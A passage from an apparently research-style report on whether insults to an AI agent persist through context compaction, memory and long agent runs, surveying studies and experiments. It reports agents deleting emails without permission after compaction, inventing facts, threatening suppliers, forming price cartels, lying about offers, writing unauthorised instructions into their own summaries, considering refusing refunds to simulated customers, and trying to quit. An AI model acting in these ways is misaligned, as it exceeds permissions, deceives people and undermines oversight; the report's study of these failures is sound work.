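5. When the new context fills up, the model writes another summary, working partly from the previous one.

Anthropic offers developers separate functions for summarising the conversation, clearing old tool results, and clearing the model's earlier reasoning. Only summarising would remove the insults themselves. Clearing tool results removes most of an agent's context but keeps the user's messages, so the insults would remain with much less other text around them. The third function could remove the agent's reasoning about how to deal with an angry user but leave the polite reply that resulted.

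After summarisation, the model can't reread the original messages unless they have been stored elsewhere. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) argues more generally that whatever a compaction discards never reaches the model later in the session. Summarising insults away also removes the agent's earlier replies and their internal states, which can carry the insults' influence forward. A harness that keeps the last few replies preserves a little of that influence.

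### An insult at hour two

Suppose an agent starts moving a company's accounts to a new database. In the second hour, its login fix breaks the tests. The user writes that the agent is useless, that a child could have done better, and that it should stop asking questions. An hour later the tests pass, the user says thank you, and the work continues calmly. In the ninth hour, the context window fills and the agent writes a summary. The summary lines below are invented, but all are plausible.

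| What happens to the insult | Line in the summary | What the agent can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | "User got angry in hour two when the login fix broke the tests. Calm since the tests passed." | The event, its cause and how it ended |
| Dropped | "Login fix done, tests pass. Next: move the accounts table." | Nothing about the user |
| Reduced to a rule | "User wants no clarifying questions." | An instruction, without the anger |
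| Reworded | "User is difficult." | A lasting trait, without the event |

The reworded line could influence the model more than the insults it replaced. Suppose it is five tokens long and the new context has grown to 10,000 tokens. With a gap of 2, those five tokens get 0.37% of a head's weight, more than four times what the hundred original tokens got at token 900,000. The line is also less accurate than the insults were, because it describes the person based on a bad ten minutes, and the hundreds of civil messages that contradicted it are gone. The model may well copy the line into the next summary, because nothing in the context gives a reason to change it.

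If an agent later guesses what an unclear request means instead of asking, the insults might seem to have made it timid, but it might just be following the user's line about clarifying questions. An experiment on insults should therefore use messages that contain no instructions, or give the comparison group the same instructions in polite words.

The line the agent writes depends partly on how the developers word the request for a summary. Such instructions can differ widely between chatbot memory systems. *Tailored to you* (2026) uses a memory prompt for a "factual, neutral summary" of the conversation, which would probably tone the insult down. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) is designed to leave out throwaway remarks. In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026), the summary preserves changes of emotion, and a separate memory stores impressions of the other speaker and the state of the relationship.

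*PersonaTree* (2026) comes closest to describing a process that would label a user "difficult". One step records each event along with the user's feeling at the time. In another, the model takes the role of a behaviour analyst and turns a list of related events into a single pattern. This could easily turn two or three angry messages into a character trait, especially if the first step records nothing from the calm ones.

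### What summaries lose and distort

Researchers have measured the loss of instructions much more than the loss of emotional events. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue. The agent never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 of the 100 sessions it deleted emails without permission afterwards. In one case the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

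Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the rule. Having the rule in the summary clearly affected what the agent did, though it didn't always prevent deletions, and most sessions without it had none.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues planted instructions in contexts of about 100,000 tokens or more, and the compaction methods kept 17% of them on average. That average hides very large differences. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Several things helped an instruction survive:

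- It came late in the context, close to the request for a summary.
- The user repeated it.
- The user called it important.
- The context was short. At 10,000 tokens, some methods kept about 90% in one of the collections.

A single outburst near the start of a long episode has none of these advantages. In real coding sessions, the agent sometimes restated an instruction while working, which gave it another chance of being included in the summary. If the agent kept mentioning the user's frustration, the insults could also have more chances of being included.

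Stronger models lose less in real sessions. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from 44 sessions with Claude Code and found that the next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judging model. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers think the model writes down what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover what it is building from its files, but not a user's preferences, such as a strong dislike of being asked questions.

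Losses can also accumulate over repeated summaries. In another experiment, a programming task included three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness prompted models to include constraints that should persist. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, since the GPT models compacted most often and lost the most rules per summary. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules and never lost all three.

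By the same logic, most summaries should drop the insults, because they aren't needed to finish a database migration. But these studies counted missing instructions, so they don't show how often a summary turns an event into a trait. There are some signs that this distortion is likely. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summarising discards exact values and exceptions first and keeps general patterns, and an outburst from a normally polite user is an exception. Shao and colleagues found that summaries could invent information as well as lose it, even in very simple tests. *MemEmo* (2026) builds conversations from events in people's lives to test how memory systems handle emotional nuance. A version with events between the user and the model would directly test the example above.

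Developers can reduce these losses by storing some information separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any lasting instructions into a list, which the harness added to each summary. This kept more than 90% of the instructions. For the message from hour two, this method should keep the request to stop asking questions and leave out the insults.

### Notes, searchable logs and memories

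In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a different approach in Codex, its coding agent, for use with GPT-6 Astra. The company said that each compaction can leave out details, such as why a fix failed. With the new feature, the agent keeps notes across context windows instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. It can also search earlier windows for an old message or test result that isn't in its notes. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

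In this system, the insults can leave the context window and still be stored word for word. The agent has to search to see them again, and it has little reason to search for insults, but it could easily find them by accident. If the login code breaks again in the tenth hour, a search for the earlier failure may return the passage in which the user lost their temper over it. The agent would then read the insults just after the same mistake had happened again, without the calm hours that followed them, and they would be among the most recent text in its context.

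Other records carry over into new episodes. OpenAI's *Memories* describes an optional Codex feature that carries stable preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls from earlier threads into later work. Claude Code similarly carries over notes from previous sessions. These systems are meant to keep information that will stay true, so they should leave out a single outburst, but they might keep a preference inferred from one, such as "prefers not to be asked questions". OpenAI advises users to treat memories as a recall aid and to put rules that must always apply in a file that the agent reads every time.

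### Models that edit their own context

Shao and colleagues went further and gave models control of the whole context. Their system copies the context into a file, which the model can edit with ordinary commands. The model then reads the edited version at the next turn. One model coordinated other agents using a scoreboard that it edited 163 times, while its context stayed at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. Another wrote a small program to shorten old search results and ran it 37 times.

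With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-27B answered 59.4% of the questions on a web-research test this way. That was 11.4% more than with the best competing method, using about a fifth less computation. Adding one sentence to the prompt changed how a model managed its context, for example by making it back up the file before every edit. So whether the insults are kept could depend on a single sentence from the developer, or on the model's own judgment of what is worth keeping.

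To decide when to edit, a model has to estimate how full its context is, and models do this poorly. The researchers gave three models the same 50 inputs of different lengths and asked how many tokens each contained. On the longer inputs, the models tended to repeat a few answers, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400. Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates were usually too low, and GPT-5.4's were the closest. Printing a token count partway through the input improved the estimates, especially when the count appeared nearer the end. In the main experiments, the harness therefore warned the model shortly before it reached the limit.

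Deleting text from the file doesn't necessarily remove its influence. Normally, the server recomputes the internal states of everything after an edit. Shao and colleagues also tried keeping the old states of later text that hadn't changed, which the model had computed while the deleted text was still there. This saved 35% of the computation without lowering accuracy. The recurrent layers continue from their state before the edit, so a deleted insult would remain mixed into it. They cite a related system, Memento, which deletes a block of reasoning but keeps the states of its summary. Those states still held useful information from the deleted block, but nobody has tested whether they could carry something like an insult.

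Shao and colleagues mention a case reported by OpenAI in which a model put unauthorised instructions into its own compaction summary, and those instructions affected how it then carried out the task.

### Which routes remain open

| Design | Can the model still read the insults directly? | How else could they affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Yes | Through later replies and their internal states |
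| Sliding window only | No | Through later replies |
| Sparse selection | Only when it selects them | Through later replies and their internal states |
| Compressed cache | Yes, in blurred form | Through later replies and their internal states |
| Recurrent layers only | No | Through the fixed-size state and later replies |
| Compaction | No | Through the summary and any replies carried over |
| Notes and searchable logs | Only after a search finds them | Through the notes |
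| Self-edited context | Until the model deletes them | Through its edits, and through old states if the server reuses them |

Real systems combine methods from several rows of the table. For example, an agent built on V4.1-Flash that compacts its context at half a million tokens would have selective access to the insults during the first half of a million-token episode, and only a summary after that.

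Documentation is most useful for ruling effects out. If a harness replaces the whole history with a summary that doesn't mention the user's anger, and keeps no log, the insults can reach the agent only through any trace they left in the summary's wording or in the files. When the insults could still reach the agent, the documentation doesn't show whether they do. Salle and colleagues tested one such case. Before each compaction, their harness saved the full history to a file and gave the agent its location. The agent could now recover every lost detail, but no model did better than with an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a research task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agents either rarely opened the file or gained nothing from it. A searchable log could hold the insults for days without the agent ever reading them.

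## Observation of long agent runs

The conversation experiments stop at about 100,000 tokens. Companies and hobbyists have run agents for much longer, over hours, weeks or months, and published accounts of what happened. Some of these agents kept up a mistaken belief or a grievance for hundreds of messages. It is often hard to tell from a log whether an old event was still affecting the agent or the agent was just continuing its own latest text.

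### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had nine models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set prices, while a sub-agent did physical jobs such as restocking. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, or five to ten hours, and ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

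At each step, the agent could read only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its own notes. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the history itself was shorter, because the total counts tokens again each time the agent reread them. About a thousand calls, each rereading up to 30,000 tokens, would account for nearly all of it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that broke down. Many of these breakdowns began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and tried to restock that morning, before the goods had arrived. They came later the same day, so the agent only needed to wait a few hours.

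In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent declared the business closed and then reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. An automatic message kept telling it to continue its mission. It replied with "the business is dead", then invented entries from a crime database, then a notice about the laws of physics, and finally an empty message. The simulation's clock advanced only when the agent used a tool, and the published excerpts show no tool use in almost 700 messages at the end of the run. Very little new can have happened in that stretch, so the agent was mostly reading its own refusals and the same reminder. The failed delivery started the breakdown, but the recent text alone could have kept it going.

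A run with Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to a lasting grudge. The agent checked its inventory once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day to threaten legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's notice. By then it was complaining about 77 days of fees. Haiku's context window filled after 32 days on average, so the original order had probably dropped out of it, and the hostility must have persisted through the agent's own emails or notes. The fee also gave the agent a new reason to complain each day, unlike an insult followed by hours of calm work.

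Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar breakdown. At message 245 it wrote that the business had failed, and at message 970 it was still writing pleas for something else to do. About a hundred messages later, it noticed the date on a delivery email, dropped a belief it had held for more than 800 messages, restocked the machine and started selling again.

### Did breakdowns follow a full window?

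Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its 30,000-token window filled up, averaged over its runs.

| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Window full (day) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
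| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation is only 0.167, and they conclude that growing input can't be the whole explanation. That figure depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation between the two columns is 0.81. (Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and lowest scores are identical, so its row probably comes from a single run.)

The higher figure doesn't show that full windows cause breakdowns either, because a model that does little each day takes more days to reach any point in the run, including the points where its window fills and where it stops selling.

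The researchers have better evidence that forgetting was not the main problem. The models could accept at least 100,000 tokens, so a 30,000-token window was well within their limits, and Haiku usually stopped selling long before its window was full. Forgetting could still have caused some failures, since an agent that stops selling 50 days after its window fills no longer has its early orders in the window. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, it did worse with more memory, which should have helped if forgetting had been the main problem. This test covered only one weak model, with five runs per setting.

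### Later versions and real businesses

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that agents still can't read back to the beginning, because the software trims their context at 69,000 tokens. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in August 2026, with an average final balance of $11,182, and that it invented supplier bids during the test.

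The main concern has moved from breakdowns to misconduct. Petersson's 2026 talk *Vending-Bench*, which has the same main title as the original paper, describes agents that formed price cartels and lied about rival offers. Performance over long runs is still uneven. In *AutoVend* (2026), an October test in which one agent manages 20 machines, four of five models did worse than a simple set of stocking rules.

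Petersson also describes a Claude Fable agent that considered refusing a refund because the customer was simulated and so couldn't be harmed. This is a problem for experiments on hostile treatment, which mostly use simulated users. A model that recognises the user as a script might ignore abuse that would affect how it behaves towards a real person, or play along.

Observing agents in real businesses avoids some of this problem. *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic let Claude run a small shop for about a month. Anthropic gave Claude a tool for keeping notes because the full history would have overwhelmed the context window. Petersson's company, Andon Labs, later put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and four radio stations.

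The radio stations ran for six months. Each of the four models started with the same prompt and $20, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, but they ended up behaving very differently. Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* (2026) reports that Gemini became fixated on pairing tragedies with pop songs and that Claude tried to quit over concerns about burnout. Random Chaos' *Six months of AI-run radio stations* describes personalities that decayed into loops of jargon.

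A jargon loop is to be expected when a station broadcasts for months with few outside prompts, because its context fills mostly with its own words. Claude's wish to quit is harder to explain. It might have built up over months of work, but the starting prompt included an instruction to run the station forever, which alone could lead Claude to talk about burnout at any time.

The models also seem to have changed during the experiment. Random Chaos lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the DJs, and both came out in April 2026. Press reports in May covered six months of broadcasting, so other models must have run those stations at first. Some of the apparent drift in a station's personality may be due to a change of model.

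### Gemini plays Pokémon

In March 2025, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*. The first run took 813 hours to finish the game, and Zhang kept changing the harness during it. The second took 406.5 hours with a fixed harness and a newer version of the model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes both runs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens, but Google reports that an agent using the model tended to repeat actions from its history rather than make new plans once the context grew well past 100,000 tokens. Google calls this observation anecdotal and gives no count of the repeated actions.

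Context length alone doesn't seem to cause the repetition. A separate copy of the same model planned routes through mazes, often with more than 100,000 tokens of context, and found paths of up to 150 moves. Its input was presumably mostly maps, while the main agent's was full of its own past moves. Repeating those moves resembles the goal drift in the trading experiments. Google doesn't say how old the repeated actions were, so they could have come from the previous hour or week.

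The agent also spent many hours looking for an item called Tea, which exists only in later remakes of the game. The idea came from the model's training data, not from any event in the run, and the agent's written goals and summaries could then preserve it. Google calls this "context poisoning" and says it can take a very long time to undo. The harness summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns and compressed those summaries again every 1,000, so a false statement in a summary could far outlast the text it came from. For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as a complete newcomer, which seems to have prevented some of these mistakes.

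Google also describes "agent panic". When its Pokémon were low on health, the agent repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal them or escape. In some of these stretches it stopped using the route planner, and its reasoning became visibly worse. This happened often enough for viewers of the stream to notice.

The trigger was the current state of the game, not a much earlier event. The repeated reasoning may have made the model play worse, but a dangerous situation could also have caused both the alarmed text and the mistakes. Google links the behaviour to periods when the danger was still present and doesn't report whether any of it continued after the Pokémon had healed. Behaviour after healing would be the useful comparison for the insults, which end long before anyone measures their effect.

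### LOCA-bench: more material, same instructions

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested agents on 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and course pages into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same while increasing the material from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, counting everything the agent would have to read through its tools. Each of the seven sizes had 75 test cases, and a program checked whether the final files were correct.

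| Model | Context window | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 260,000 | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Claude and DeepSeek lost their oldest text once they exceeded their windows, so their scores at 256,000 tokens are little evidence of how well they use text they can still read. Lost text can't explain Gemini's drop, since all the material would have fitted in its window several times over. But as with CorpusQA, length wasn't the only thing that changed, because the larger tasks also had more exams to find. With 75 cases per score, differences of less than about ten points could be due to chance.

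The agents also put in less effort than the larger tasks needed. As the material grew beyond 96,000 tokens, most models did not make more tool calls. With 128,000 tokens of material, Gemini's runs averaged only 101,000 tokens in total, so it typically finished without reading everything. One agent that had to search a catalogue of more than 200 products stopped after finding nothing suitable in the first 100. Another correctly read a vibration value as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. Nobody had insulted any of these agents, so skipped checks late in a long episode needn't be a reaction to abuse.

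Keeping raw material out of the context helped. When the models could write code that called the tools and returned only the result, GPT-5.2's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%, and both models' runs became shorter. Summarising the history made little difference. Claude's score fell from 34.0% to 26.7% in Anthropic's own agent framework. Apparently, this was because it launched subagents without the tools they needed, wasted context on them and later made up some of the missing details.

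### What Anthropic records about affect

Developers can see far more conversations than outside researchers can. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports on the model's affect (how positive or negative its text sounds) in training, real use and simulated audits.

During training, graders rated transcripts 4.17 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. Strong distress was rare, peaking at 0.2% of transcripts. In one example, the model changed its mind 30 times on a probability problem with two defensible answers, groaning more and more in capital letters before it settled on one. The problem hadn't changed, so the growing frustration seems to be another case of a model reacting to its own recent text.

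To study real use, Anthropic ran automated graders over about 40,000 conversations in its chat product and a similar number of Claude Code sessions from pre-release trials of the model.

| Affect | Chat | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive | 51.4% | 17.7% |
| Neutral | 44.8% | 79.9% |
| Negative | 3.8% | 2.4% |

In chat, task failure accounted for 94.1% of the conversations with negative affect, abuse by the user for 4.4%, and requests for illegal content for 1.5%. Abuse thus accounted for negative affect in about one in 600 of all chat conversations. In Claude Code, the setting most similar to the case of insults at token 20,000, nearly all negative affect came from task failure.

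These figures don't show how often abuse leads to negative affect, because Anthropic doesn't report how many users were abusive in total. They may also understate the role of hostility. The largest group of task failures, 40.1% of negative conversations, involved repeated errors that the user had to correct, and some of those users were probably angry. A conversation in which a user swears at Claude over a bug could reasonably be classified as either task failure or abuse.

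In about 3,200 simulated audits, Opus 5 had the highest apparent wellbeing of the models Anthropic measured, though it expressed a negative view of itself more often than Opus 4.8 did.

All of these measurements give each transcript or conversation an overall grade for affect, so a session in which Claude sounded upset for one reply can get the same grade as one in which it never recovered. Grading every reply separately would show how long negative affect lasts after an abusive message. The graders already exist, and Anthropic could start with the few dozen chats it attributed to abuse.

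Anthropic also monitors the model for misconduct when its own staff use it. It found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, all apparently aimed at finishing the user's task, and no malicious actions. This is mild evidence that the model doesn't take revenge for abuse, but Anthropic's staff may rarely abuse it, and such monitoring wouldn't detect an agent that had merely become curt or timid.

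Insults become more common as chats go on, but the operators of the long runs above haven't reported a case where a user abused an agent, then worked with it calmly for hours while someone tracked its behaviour.

### Turning a log into an experiment

If an agent is curt at hour nine after an insult at hour two, the log alone can't show whether the insult was the cause. That requires a deletion test, in which the agent is rerun with the insult removed from its context, and none of these long runs included one.

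The published cases are also a selective sample. Backlund and Petersson's most vivid excerpts come from the shortest and worst runs, and an agent that was insulted at hour two and carried on normally is unlikely to be reported. The cases show that an agent can keep up a grievance for weeks of simulated time, but not how often this happens.

A full transcript can also mislead, because it contains text that the agent could no longer see. A reader of the Haiku log can scroll back to the original order, but the order had probably left the agent's context by the time of the one-second notice. To tell whether the agent could still read an old event directly, researchers need the exact input to each call, including any summaries and notes.

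Petersson's company has a method that could solve much of this. The company copies a real agent's history up to a chosen moment and continues from there in simulation, as many times as it likes. A listener once asked the Gemini radio station for a song associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. The company replayed that request 25 times with each model from a copy of the station. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Petersson reports that agents continuing from a real history show much less awareness of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

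The replays varied the model and kept the history fixed. To test the effect of the insults, a researcher would use one model and delete the insults from its history, both with the later replies kept and with them regenerated. If the agent apologised in 15% of its answers after insults and 5% without them, a deletion test with 25 trials of each version would typically give about four apologies against one, which could easily be chance. Detecting that difference reliably would take around 140 trials of each version.
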